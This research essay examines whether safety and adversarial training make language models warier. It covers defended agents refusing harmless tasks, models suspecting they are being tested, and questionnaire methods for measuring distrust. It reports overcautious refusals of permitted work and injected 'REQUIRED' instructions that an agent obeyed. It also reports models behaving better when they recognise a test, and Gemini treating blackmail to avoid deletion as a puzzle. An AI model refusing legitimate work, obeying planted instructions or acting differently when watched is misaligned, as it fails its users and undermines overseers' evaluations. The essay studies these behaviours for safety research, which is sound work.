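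If an agent fails before any tool has returned anything, distrust of tool results can't be the cause. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) looked at each agent's first action. Copies of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B trained with the original SecAlign refused 47% and 46% of harmless AgentDojo tasks at this first step, compared with 1% and 0% for the undefended models. In one refusal, the model said it could not interact with files, although it had a tool for listing them. Copies trained with StruQ, an older defence, produced unusable commands about 70% of the time, which looks like lost skill. A Meta-SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B never refused at the first step and produced unusable commands only 5% of the time.

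Li and Zhao's overall completion rates are harder to interpret. Completed tasks and time-outs add up to 100% for every model, so a run that finished early with the wrong result may count as a success. Li and Zhao also put attack-like phrases into some tool outputs, so the rates don't measure performance on clean tasks alone.

Confusion about whose instructions to follow is another possibility. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), SecAlign's performance falls sharply in three-turn conversations once it has read untrusted text. The model keeps answering an earlier instruction, or treats the user's next instruction as data for the previous one. Its training examples had only one turn, so it may simply have learned that the real instruction always comes first, even though the user might feel ignored or distrusted.

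A better test would compare a version where the user names a necessary step in the original request with one where the agent learns of the same step from a tool output. Some steps should be trivial, such as opening a second file, and others consequential, such as changing a password. The three explanations then predict different results.

| Explanation | Trivial step, named by user | Trivial step, named in tool output | Consequential step, named by user | Consequential step, named in tool output |
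|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of tool results | Does it | Stops or skips it | Does it | Stops or skips it |
| Deference | Does it | Does it | Asks first | Asks first |
| Lost skill | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

For trivial steps, let $s_{\text{user}}$ and $s_{\text{tool}}$ be the shares of tasks completed when the step comes from the user and from a tool output. The increase in distrust is

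$$D=(s_{\text{user}}-s_{\text{tool}})_{\text{after}}-(s_{\text{user}}-s_{\text{tool}})_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose the original model completes 90% of the tasks when the user names the step and 88% when a tool result does, while the trained copy completes 86% and 61%. Then $D=25-2=23$ points. The four-point drop on steps named by the user is a separate loss of skill, and comparing total completion rates would mix this loss with the distrust that $D$ measures. A control fine-tune should show $D$ near zero.

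The test should also vary the wording of harmless text. *PIPETTE* suggests that a trained model may abort whenever such text contains a command, but doesn't count how often this happens. The model could read "Publish the syllabus first" in one version and "Enrolment requires a published syllabus" in another. If it stops only at the command, it has learned a cue from the attacks rather than a general distrust of the source.

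Finally, the test should include guidance the agent should ignore. Chen and colleagues describe a project file that listed extra coding steps as "REQUIRED for tests to pass", and their defended model carried them out, including one that used weak cryptography. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks they examined on one benchmark, the model also completed the user's real task. An agent that obeys every plausible instruction would score perfectly on the legitimate steps, so researchers need both legitimate and illegitimate instructions to tell good judgement from gullibility.

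## Measuring how often a model suspects a test

A model may distrust its whole situation, not just one email. Some models write, in a reply or in the reasoning before it, that the user is probably testing them or that the scenario is fake. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief that it is being tested, whether stated or only represented internally.

A model that suspects it is being tested is often right. Safety testers put models into invented companies full of invented emails, and a model that notices this has interpreted the evidence correctly. Its suspicion is a form of general wariness only if it is also suspicious of real people making real requests.

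### False alarms

Suppose two models each suspect a test in 600 of 1,000 tests. In 1,000 real conversations, the first suspects a test 5 times and the second 300 times. The first is good at spotting tests, while the second is suspicious of nearly everyone, but a study that used only tests would give both a score of 60%. The missing number is the false-alarm rate:

$$f=\frac{\text{real, ordinary conversations that the model takes for tests}}{\text{all real, ordinary conversations checked}}$$

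Even a low false-alarm rate can matter, because real conversations vastly outnumber tests. If one conversation in 10,000 is a test, the first model, with its false-alarm rate of 0.5%, will be right only about 1.2% of the time when it suspects a test.

If adversarial training causes this kind of wariness, $f$ should rise more in the adversarially trained copy than in a control fine-tune. Nearly all the published rates come from tests, so they are weak evidence about $f$.

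### Counting what the model says

The simplest measure is the share of transcripts in which the model mentions a test without being asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports such remarks or refusals in about 13% of transcripts from an automated auditor, an AI model that plays the users and tools in invented scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found 16.6% for Sonnet 4.5 in its own scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found 58% for Sonnet 4.5 and 22% for Opus 4.1.

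Opus 4.1 scored 1.6% on one set of scenarios and 22% on another, so, as with refusals, comparing scores from different tests is not very useful. But both outside groups found a large increase in Sonnet 4.5.

The increase in suspicion did not come with more refusals of harmless requests. On Anthropic's harmless prompts about sensitive topics, Sonnet 4 refused 0.15% and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.02%, a difference within the margin of error. A model can evidently become much quicker to suspect a test and still answer ordinary questions as willingly as before.

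The measured rate also depends on how suspicion is defined. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, describes a classifier that read the reasoning of Muse Spark, the model behind the Meta AI assistant. Averaged across evaluations, 10.9% of samples contained some hint of suspicion, 3.9% explicit recognition of a test and 0.7% complete certainty.

Some hints that a model suspects a test are very mild. When a question could not be answered from people's names alone, Muse Spark wrote in its reasoning that it was "a test for stereotyping" and concluded that there was too little information. Such a remark need not show distrust, since a student could say the same of an exam question without distrusting anybody.

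| Benchmark | What it tests | Public? | Samples | Any suspicion | Explicit recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench | Lying | Yes | 898 | 35.8% | 12.9% |
| DeceptionBench, several turns | Lying | Yes | 595 | 35.6% | 12.9% |
| ImpossibleBench | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Yes | 100 | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| AbstentionBench | Declining questions that have no answer | Yes | 1,178 | 8.5% | 2.6% |
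| CharXiv, images removed | Making up missing images | Yes | 2,978 | 7.0% | 0.9% |
| IHEval | Handling conflicting instructions | Yes | 9,131 | 6.8% | 2.6% |
| Underspecified Intent | Interpreting ambiguous requests | No | 2,042 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Underlying User Intent | Finding the need behind a request | No | 834 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing too readily | No | 1,319 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Meta's summary gives average rates of 19.8% on public benchmarks and 2.0% on internal ones, but its detailed results give 17.6% and 1.0%. The six public rates in the table do average 17.6%. Counting every sample equally gives 9.9% and 1.2%. The public rate drops because the two versions of DeceptionBench are small and have by far the highest rates. By all of these figures, suspicion was much more common on public benchmarks.

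The internal rates suggest that Muse Spark rarely voices suspicion when a prompt looks like an ordinary request. They are not false-alarm rates, however, because the internal prompts were also tests.

On some benchmarks, Muse Spark was more cautious when it voiced suspicion that it was being tested. It correctly declined to answer in more than 80% of the AbstentionBench samples where it voiced suspicion, and in 57% of the others. It also made up the contents of missing images less often when it was suspicious (14% against 32%). Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or obvious trick questions may have prompted both the suspicion and the right answer. Meta treats the comparison as preliminary.

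Counting remarks can also miss a model that suspects a test and doesn't mention it. Even a correct remark can rest on reasoning that would fail elsewhere. In one invented scenario, Sonnet 4.5 cited running as an autonomous agent and being able to edit configuration files as warning signs. Anthropic points out that both are fairly common in real use. The model was right that this scenario was a test, but the same reasoning could make it suspicious of a software engineer who gives it an ordinary task.

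### Asking the model directly

Testers can instead show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. This measures how well the model can tell tests from real use, which is separate from how readily it mentions tests. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier Claude models when AISI asked it to do this, although it mentioned tests unprompted far more often. Similarly, Apollo saw more evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before, but Meta found that the model's ability to tell tests from deployment was limited.

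That combination could come from a model that suspects a test too easily, or from one that notices only the most obvious tests and always says so. We can't tell which without data from real conversations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compares 89 real coding sessions by Anthropic staff with several kinds of audit. Researchers added a final question to each transcript, asking Opus 4.8 how likely the conversation was to be a synthetic evaluation. Opus 4.8 easily distinguished the fully simulated audits from the real sessions. It had more trouble with audits that continued a real session on a working computer system, though these consisted almost entirely of real material.

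The researchers summarised the scores with ROC curves, which plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. Leaving ties aside, the area under such a curve is

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s_{\text{test}}>s_{\text{real}})$$

where $s_{\text{test}}$ and $s_{\text{real}}$ are the model's scores for a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real session. The area shows how well the model ranks the two kinds of transcript, but not how suspicious it is overall. If training added 20 points to every score, real sessions included, the curve would not move at all, even though the model would have become warier of everyone. Anthropic also notes that its result is only a relative judgement.

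To detect such a shift, researchers would have to fix a cut-off before training and count how many real sessions exceed it afterwards. They would need many more than 89 sessions, because even if none of the 89 exceeded the cut-off, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.3%, at 95% confidence. Coding sessions at an AI company are also a narrow sample of ordinary use. Asking the model whether it is being tested also introduces the idea, so its answers may overstate how much it would have suspected a test unprompted.

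### Reading internal features

A third approach is to look for suspicion in the model's activations. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content. Its researchers compared an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 with the final model to see which features had become more active during post-training.

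One feature responds to false statements and made-up terms, and makes words such as "fake" and "suspicious" more likely. It grew more than any other feature on honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. It also ranked first on scenarios about sabotaging research, third on financial crime and fifth on blackmail. For the honeypots, the researchers measured the feature only on the prompt, so the growth there did not simply reflect the model's own remarks about tests.

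On generic chat questions, by contrast, the ten features whose activations increased most were related to things like the format of the conversation and the beginnings of questions. On documents like those used in pretraining, activations barely changed. If training had made the model suspicious of everything, the "fake" feature might have ranked high on ordinary text too. These results are some of the best evidence that the change was specific to unusual scenarios, although a small increase on ordinary chat could easily fall outside the top ten.

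Anthropic also weakened Sonnet 4.5's internal representations linked to suspecting a test. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more, so part of its good behaviour in these tests seems to have depended on recognising them. It still behaved no worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. The effect was weaker in the later Claude Opus 4.5, and disturbing unrelated features sometimes changed that model's scores by a similar amount.

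Internal measures can pick up suspicion that the model never states. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used an experimental tool that translates activations into short descriptions. In about 5% of sampled episodes from the model's reinforcement learning, the tool found signs that the model was considering a grader when neither the prompt nor its own output mentioned one. Anthropic doesn't yet trust the tool to give precise rates. Any such suspicion was correct in these episodes, because reinforcement learning does score the model's output.

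### Gemini's invented worlds

The clearest false alarms come from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2025, an author on the forum LessWrong documented the model treating ordinary requests, and even the current date, as fabricated. In 2026, when a user asked who led the US Department of War, the model's reasoning treated real news from that year as satire or an alternate reality. When asked another question about current events, it reasoned that the search results were probably simulated and that someone was testing how it handled them. It still usually gave a sensible answer, so neither a refusal count nor an accuracy score would have revealed the problem.

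These anecdotes don't give a rate, and they have a likely cause other than distrust of people. Gemini often seemed to assume that it was still 2024, which would make accurate news from 2026 look invented. Training against prompt injection might add to the problem by teaching a model to doubt surprising text from its tools, but that is speculation. One check would be to ask similar questions about events from before the model's training cutoff. If outdated knowledge is the cause, the suspicion should mostly disappear.

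A model can think a situation is fake without being wary. In a 2026 study on the Alignment Forum, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined how Gemini reasoned about contrived scenarios. The scenarios were 40 workplace tasks that put pressure on ethical rules, a number-guessing game in which the model could cheat, and a story in which an AI could blackmail an executive to avoid deletion. A judge model read Gemini's full reasoning and sorted the runs in which Gemini clearly treated the scenario as contrived.

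| What Gemini took the scenario for | Unethical actions compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap, such as a jailbreak or honeypot | Fewer |
| A safety evaluation | Fewer |
| A puzzle or test of ability | More |
| A simulation or role-play | More |

Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when it clearly thought the scenario was contrived as it did overall. In some runs it treated blackmail as the solution to a puzzle. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* similarly reports that Gemini tends to play along when it detects fiction. Only the belief that the scenario is a trap looks much like distrust, so a measure that counts every run in which a model thinks the scenario is fake would mix wariness with playing along, which is close to its opposite.

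These are correlations, as the DeepMind team acknowledges. They didn't change what Gemini believed and watch its behaviour follow.

### What makes models suspicious

The evidence on adversarial training comes from Anthropic, which expanded its safety training before Sonnet 4.5 to cover more behaviours like those in its tests. The company expects this contributed to the model's suspicion. Some of the training scenarios closely resembled the honeypots, which are built to tempt a model into misbehaving, so training on them was a kind of adversarial training. Anthropic also found similar remarks about tests in transcripts from the later stages of training, mostly in scenarios where an agent faced a high-stakes ethical choice.

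Opus 4.5 provides a rough check, because Anthropic didn't train it on any prompts like the honeypots. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2025), the training instead included requests from users who had a convenient but unethical way to solve a problem. An early snapshot mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but the rate rose with further training and ended at about Sonnet 4.5's level.

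Honeypots therefore aren't necessary for this much suspicion. Anthropic attributes the suspicion partly to training that helped Opus 4.5 reason about why users send particular prompts. The model may have learned that testing is one possible motive and applied that to the audits.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to safety training that causes general wariness, since the model seems to have learned to question people's motives and applied that habit elsewhere. But the suspicion showed up in audits, where someone really was pushing the model to misbehave. The explanation is also a hypothesis, since Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many ways besides the honeypots.

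Later Claude models do not show a steady trend. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic as finding that stated suspicion fell in Opus 4.6, although the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic's own audit showed stated suspicion rising again in Opus 4.8, though it stayed below Sonnet 4.5's level. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that Petri, a public auditing tool, showed the opposite change. Because the direction of the change depends on the auditing tool, the results for Opus 4.8 are weak evidence about the effect of training.

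Reinforcement learning in artificial environments is another plausible cause, even when it involves no attacks. A model trained on thousands of graded tasks may learn to treat the next one as graded too. Opus 4.8 sometimes remarked that it might be in a test and then worked out what an evaluator would want. Anthropic says this was rare, including in ordinary use by its staff.

Muse Spark may have suspected a test more often on public benchmarks than on internal ones because it had encountered the public ones in training. Published tests, including personality questionnaires, can end up in training data along with discussions of them. Muse Spark sometimes named Apollo in its reasoning, so it had almost certainly read about such groups. But exposure probably doesn't explain the whole gap. DeceptionBench includes prompts that tell the model to lie, and a model could recognise that as a test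 without having seen it before. Meta also suggests that its internal scenarios may have looked more realistic.

Much of the suspicion in all these studies was also correct. Anthropic observes that Sonnet 4.5 mostly voiced suspicion in situations that a human reader would find very odd. When Anthropic removed the filter that rejected the least realistic scenarios, the model's suspicion scores were about 25% higher.

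To separate the effect of adversarial training from these other causes, researchers could train copies of one model with and without it, keeping the amount of reinforcement learning the same, and then show every copy the same real conversations. Some should be ordinary, such as a request to fix a spreadsheet. Others should be strange, such as a user who keeps changing their mind, a surprising news story or an agent with unusually broad permissions. The strange conversations would serve the same purpose as near-miss prompts in tests of refusals. If the adversarially trained copy became more suspicious only of the strange conversations, it would probably have learned what tests look like. If it also became more suspicious of the ordinary ones, it would have become wary in general.

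## Giving a questionnaire to a model and checking that its score is stable

Giving a model a questionnaire takes much less work than building an invented company for it to work in. The model rates statements such as "I am wary of others", and researchers compare its average rating before and after adversarial training. The score is a self-description, which may not match what the model does. A more basic problem is that a model's ratings can shift when someone merely reorders the questions, so researchers need to know how large such shifts are before they can attribute a change in score to the training.

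### Choosing a scale

Several questionnaires designed for people bear on wariness, but not all of them measure distrust.

| Scale | Typical content | Weakness as a measure of distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust facet of agreeableness | "I believe that others have good intentions" | Few items |
| General trust | "Most people are basically honest" | Often no reverse-scored items |
| Hostility or cynicism | Suspicion of other people's motives | Can mix distrust with resentment |
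| Neuroticism | Worry, tension, low mood | Not about other people |
| GAD-7 | How often anxiety has bothered someone in the past two weeks | Covers symptoms, and a model has no past two weeks |

The Big Five personality traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each has narrower parts called facets. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) lists trust as a facet of agreeableness, and anxiety and angry hostility as facets of neuroticism.

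A high neuroticism score doesn't measure distrust. The neuroticism scale of the Big Five Inventory (BFI) has eight items, such as "Worries a lot" and "Gets nervous easily", and none mentions other people. A model could get the highest possible score and still believe everything its users tell it. The BFI's agreeableness scale isn't much better, because only one of its nine items is about trust. If a model's rating of that item alone fell by two points, its agreeableness score would fall by just 0.22.

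Longer questionnaires measure these traits separately. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical test of 567 true-or-false statements. The inventory has separate scales for anxiety, anger and cynicism, of which cynicism is the closest to distrust.

Rewriting items to suit a language model can change what they measure. *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) changed "Is generally trusting" to "Tends to accept premises without question". A sensible assistant could agree with the first and disagree with the second. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) instead used 300 new items about how models behave. Its guardedness scale covers general caution and refusing ambiguous requests, so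 it fits the cautious side of wariness better than the human scales do.

### Collecting the ratings

As with refusal counts, the system prompt and the model's role must stay the same before and after training. In six of the ten models that Wu and colleagues tested, changing the system prompt changed which belief the untrained model chose most often. The instructions matter too. Tosato and colleagues begin theirs with "You are participating in a psychological evaluation", which could affect a model that training has made more suspicious of tests.

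Researchers can present each item in a fresh conversation, or present all the items in one conversation, with the earlier questions and answers left in the context. Fresh conversations prevent one answer from influencing the next. Some studies work the items into a therapy-style conversation, which adds much more context.

The simplest way to get a rating is to have the model write a number. Researchers who can see the probability $p(r)$ of each rating $r$ can calculate an expected rating instead:

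$$E=\sum_{r=1}^{5} r\,p(r)$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to a rating of 4 and 0.45 to a rating of 3. Its expected rating is 3.55. At temperature zero, where a model always writes its most probable token, it answers 4. If training swaps the two probabilities, the expected rating falls by only 0.1, but the written answer falls from 4 to 3.

Averaging many written answers at a higher temperature also solves this problem. Contreras asked 25 models every item 30 times at temperature 1. In the seven models whose probabilities were available, the average written rating correlated almost perfectly with the expected rating (r = 0.999). A single reading of the probabilities can therefore replace 30 runs, as long as the model gives the number without writing anything before it.

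Refused items need to be counted separately. If adversarial training made a model refuse the items about hostility, its average score could change even if its ratings on the other items stayed the same. Lee and colleagues found that eight models refused 53.9% of BFI items when they could reply freely and 30.8% in a multiple-choice format. In the newer models Contreras tested, the refusal rate was below 0.1%.

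### Reverse-scored items

On a balanced trust scale, agreement indicates trust on half the items and distrust on the other half. The four items below come from the International Personality Item Pool, a public-domain collection, but the ratings are invented. Each item is rated from 1 to 5, and the distrust items are reverse-scored as 6 minus the rating.

| Item | Starting model | Adversarially trained copy | Model that always answers 4 |
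|---|---|---|---|
| I believe that others have good intentions | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| I trust what people say | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I am wary of others (reversed) | 2 → 4 | 3 → 3 | 4 → 2 |
| I suspect hidden motives in others (reversed) | 2 → 4 | 3 → 3 | 4 → 2 |
| **Trust score** | **4.00** | **3.25** | **3.00** |

The model that always answers 4 gets a middling score, although a 4 means agreement both on items about trusting people and on items about being wary of them. If the scale had no reversed items, this model would score 4.00, the same as the starting model.

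A low or middling trust score can therefore come from two very different sets of answers. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give a simple way to separate them. Let $F$ be the average rating on the forward items and $R$ the average on the reversed items, before reversing. Then

$$\text{trust}=3+\frac{F-R}{2},\qquad \text{bias}=\frac{F+R}{2}-3$$

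The starting model has a trust score of 4 and a bias of 0, while the model that always answers 4 has a trust score of 3 and a bias of 1.

Refusal training might make a model more likely to disagree with any statement. If it lowered all four of the starting model's ratings by one point, to 3, 3, 1 and 1, the trust score would stay at 4 and the bias would fall to −1. On a general trust scale with no reversed items, the same change would look like a one-point drop in trust.

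Meyer and colleagues found that this kind of bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with the forward items agreed less with the reversed ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Five models gave the same number to every item.

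Two copies of one model probably share much of their bias, so most of it should cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. But fine-tuning can change how a model uses the scale. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 study, GPT-4o rated BFI items while playing assigned characters. It chose 1 or 5 for 29.8% of its ratings before fine-tuning, 60.4% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 27.1% after fine-tuning on secure code.

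### Scenario tests

A scenario test describes a situation and asks the model to choose a response, so the model doesn't have to rate itself. The best-known example is TRAIT, which Lee and colleagues built from 71 items in the BFI and a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 descriptions of personality and wrote five situations for each, which gave 8,000 questions. Each question has four options, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it.

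In one question, a user takes walks to clear their mind but finds that inviting friends makes the walks sociable instead of peaceful. Suggesting solo walks counts towards low extraversion, and suggesting that the user keep inviting friends counts towards high. Two psychology professionals judged the options in a sample of 200 questions and agreed with the intended level 97.5% of the time.

TRAIT's format makes models less sensitive to the order of the options. Swapping the options changed 33.5% of answers on the Big Five part of TRAIT, compared with 62.0% on the BFI. The format did not make models less sensitive to wording, as paraphrasing changed 24.5% of answers on TRAIT and 22.9% on the BFI. Answers also depend heavily on the situation. For about half of the agreeableness descriptions, a model's five answers split three to two, so a score based on a handful of scenarios would be very unstable.

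TRAIT would need changes to measure wariness. Lee and colleagues score agreeableness as a whole, so someone would have to pick out the scenarios about trust. Many questions are also requests for advice, and a model that tells a user to be careful with strangers may still trust the user.

Ratings and scenarios can also give conflicting results. Contreras wrote both kinds of item for the same behaviours, and the models' rankings on one were unrelated to their rankings on the other (average r = −0.07). A study that finds a shift in one format should therefore check for it in the other.

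### Checking that a score is stable

Psychologists test stability by giving people the same questionnaire twice, some time apart, and correlating the scores. For short Big Five scales, the correlation is typically 0.65 to 0.85, according to *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026). That paper avoids the term "test-retest reliability" for models, because running a model again on the same prompt shows only the randomness in how it picks tokens. At temperature zero there is almost no randomness, so two matching runs are little evidence that the score is stable.

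Averages over many items are steadier than single answers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), models asked the same question twice gave the same answer 70.5% of the time, and the two answers correlated at 0.55. Averages over 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires correlated at 0.915 across 50 models. However, a steady habit of agreeing would also produce a high correlation.

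A more demanding check is to reword the items without changing their meaning. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) did this with questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They gave the original and reworded versions to 17 models and 150 people, since people also change some answers when the wording changes. Most of the models were about as consistent as the people.

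The models answered much less consistently when Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, about what random choices would give. But *AuAu* (2026) found that reversing the options on a questionnaire about authoritarianism moved scores by only 0.03 on average. The two results are compatible because the first counts every changed answer, while increases and decreases can cancel out in the second.

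Order effects can change between the two measurements in a before-and-after study. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracked one model through its training and found that the effect of answer order varied more from item to item after the DPO stage. The safest approach is to give every item in both answer orders at every checkpoint and average the results.

### Cronbach's alpha and repeated runs

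Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of whether the items on a scale belong together. For $k$ items,

$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across respondents and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of their total scores. If people who trust what others say also tend to think that others mean well, the totals vary more and alpha rises. Four items with equal variances and correlations of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.8.

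Cronbach's alpha needs respondents who differ from one another. Suppose researchers give one model four trust items, each in a separate conversation, repeat this 1,000 times and treat each run as a person. The random variation in each answer is independent of the others, so the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances. Alpha is then about zero, even if the model describes itself coherently. At temperature zero, the answers don't vary and alpha is undefined.

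Many runs of one model therefore count as one respondent. They only make the average for that model under that prompt more precise. Contreras counted 25 models with 30 runs each as 25 respondents. Jung and colleagues didn't calculate alpha, because it isn't clear what a proper sample of models would be.

Vasiliuk and colleagues created respondents by giving each model 100 short character descriptions, and most alphas were around 0.8. This shows that the models played their characters coherently, but it is little evidence of how consistently the ordinary assistant answers. Alpha calculated across different models can also mislead, because a general tendency to agree raises scores on all the forward-scored items together. Vasiliuk and colleagues had to exclude one model that answered "true" 96% of the time.

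### How much ratings vary

Tosato and colleagues measured several sources of variation in one set of 29 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. They gave the models the 71 questionnaire items from which TRAIT was developed and collected more than two million ratings. They used six of the models only in the experiments on reasoning.

In the main experiment, each model answered the questions in 250 random orders, one question at a time, with the earlier questions still in its context. The temperature was zero, so nearly all the variation came from the order. Tosato and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each question, then repeated the process under other conditions.

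| Condition | Effect on variation in ratings |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Less variation, but standard deviations still above 0.3 in models with over 400 billion parameters |
| 100 rewordings, compared with reordering | More in the four largest models, no clear difference in 19 smaller ones |
| Earlier questions and answers in view | Less in the four largest models, more in the 19 smaller ones |
| Reasoning before answering | More |
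| Items rewritten for language models | No clear difference |

When the models reasoned before answering, they wrote different justifications on different runs and so arrived at different ratings. They were also usually more confident in each rating than they were without reasoning, so a model's confidence is a poor guide to how stable its ratings are. This experiment used a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models work badly at zero.

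The evidence on conversation history is mixed. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues) found that including the history made seven models more consistent. This may be because a model copies the pattern of its earlier answers, which would make its ratings steadier but not more accurate.

In their 2025 preprint, Tosato and colleagues reported that reordering moved scores by an average of 20% of the scale, and that the standard deviations of the largest models exceeded 0.4. In the conference version, they lowered the second figure to 0.3 and described the shifts from reordering only as large.

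If each question has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the errors are independent, the average of eight questions would be more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.3/√8, or about 0.11. The errors may not be independent, because an early answer can pull several later ones in the same direction. Tosato and colleagues also suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. That goes well beyond their evidence, which consists of ratings and has no comparison with people who answered the same questions in different orders.

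### Scoring from activations

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, estimate a trait from a model's activations instead of its ratings. The model answers a set of questions under three prompts, one that encourages the trait, one that discourages it and one that is neutral. A judge model scores the first two sets of answers from 0 to 100. If $\bar h$ is the average activation under each prompt and $s$ the average score, then

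$$c=\frac{(\bar h_{\text{neu}}-\bar h_{\text{neg}})\cdot(\bar h_{\text{pos}}-\bar h_{\text{neg}})}{\lVert\bar h_{\text{pos}}-\bar h_{\text{neg}}\rVert^2},\qquad \hat s=s_{\text{neg}}+c\,(s_{\text{pos}}-s_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $c$ measures how far the neutral activations lie along the line from "discouraged" to "encouraged". If the discouraged answers score 10, the encouraged ones score 90, and the neutral activations lie 40% of the way along, the trait score is 42.

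These scores were very stable. Across ten sets of prompts, the standard deviation of Qwen-2.5-7B's neuroticism score was 0.83 points out of 100, compared with 18.10 on a 50-item questionnaire and 8.98 on a 120-item one. However, some of the reworded questionnaire items differ in meaning. One version changed "I have a vivid imagination" to "I tend to daydream and mentally explore possibilities", and a person could reasonably rate the two differently. Part of the questionnaires' variation may therefore come from differences between the questions.

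Activation scores can vary with a prompt's length and punctuation, as *Neural Transparency* (2025) found when it used a similar method to score system prompts.

Adversarial training could also distort the scores by changing the two ends of the line. Suppose the trained copy refuses to play a hostile character, so its "encouraged" answers score 50 instead of 90. If its neutral activations were still 40% of the way along the line, its hostility score would fall from 42 to 26, even if its ordinary behaviour hadn't changed. To avoid this, researchers could take both the line and the judge's scores from the starting model and use them for every copy.

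### The smallest detectable shift

The standard deviation across rewordings, $\sigma$, determines how small a shift researchers can detect. If they test each copy with $W$ independently chosen wordings, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/W}$. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true shift has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

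$$d_{\min}\approx 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/W}$$

The table applies this to the standard deviations that Ma and colleagues report for Qwen-2.5-7B. All figures are in points out of 100, so 25 points equal one step on a 1-to-5 rating scale.

| Trait and method | σ | Detectable shift, 1 wording | Detectable shift, 10 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, 50-item questionnaire | 5.90 | 23.4 | 7.4 |
| Agreeableness, 120-item questionnaire | 4.21 | 16.7 | 5.3 |
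| Agreeableness, activations | 0.68 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Neuroticism, 50-item questionnaire | 18.10 | 71.7 | 22.7 |
| Neuroticism, 120-item questionnaire | 8.98 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| Neuroticism, activations | 0.83 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

With a single wording, the 50-item questionnaire could miss almost any plausible change in neuroticism. Using several wordings helps, and using the same ones for both copies of the model helps further. If the two copies' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across wordings, using the same wordings reduces the smallest detectable shift by about 30%.

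A trust score would be noisier than these full scales. In the 120-item questionnaire, agreeableness has 24 items, and its trust facet has only four of them. If the noise is independent from item to item, the standard deviation for trust is √6 times that of agreeableness, or about 10 points. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also reports that errors tend to be larger on the shortest questionnaires. With ten wordings, the smallest detectable shift in trust would be about 13 points, or half a point on the rating scale.

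The invented fall in trust from 4.00 to 3.25 is about 19 points, so this test would probably detect it. But the calculation leaves out differences between training runs. If those differences had a standard deviation of 5 points and researchers trained each version three times, the smallest detectable shift would rise to about 17 points. The invented fall would be only slightly larger than that.

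## What questionnaire studies say about safety training

In most published results, chat models rate themselves as calmer and more agreeable than the base models they came from. If safety training made models wary and questionnaires could detect it, chat models should instead rate themselves as less trusting, and perhaps more worried. The main exception to this pattern is a study in which chatbots played therapy clients, and their scores depended heavily on how the interviewer treated them.

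### Base models and their instruct versions

Han and colleagues compared six open base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with their instruct versions, which the developers had post-trained. Each model rated itself on the BFI and a self-regulation questionnaire. It answered each item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

The instruct versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Han and colleagues put the differences at about 1.5 standard deviations for openness, half of one for agreeableness and one for neuroticism. Those sizes are doubtful, because they seem to come from the coefficients of a logistic regression that guesses which kind of model gave a set of answers:

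$$\ln\frac{P(\text{instruct})}{P(\text{base})}=b_0+1.48\,O-1.20\,N+0.74\,A+\dots$$

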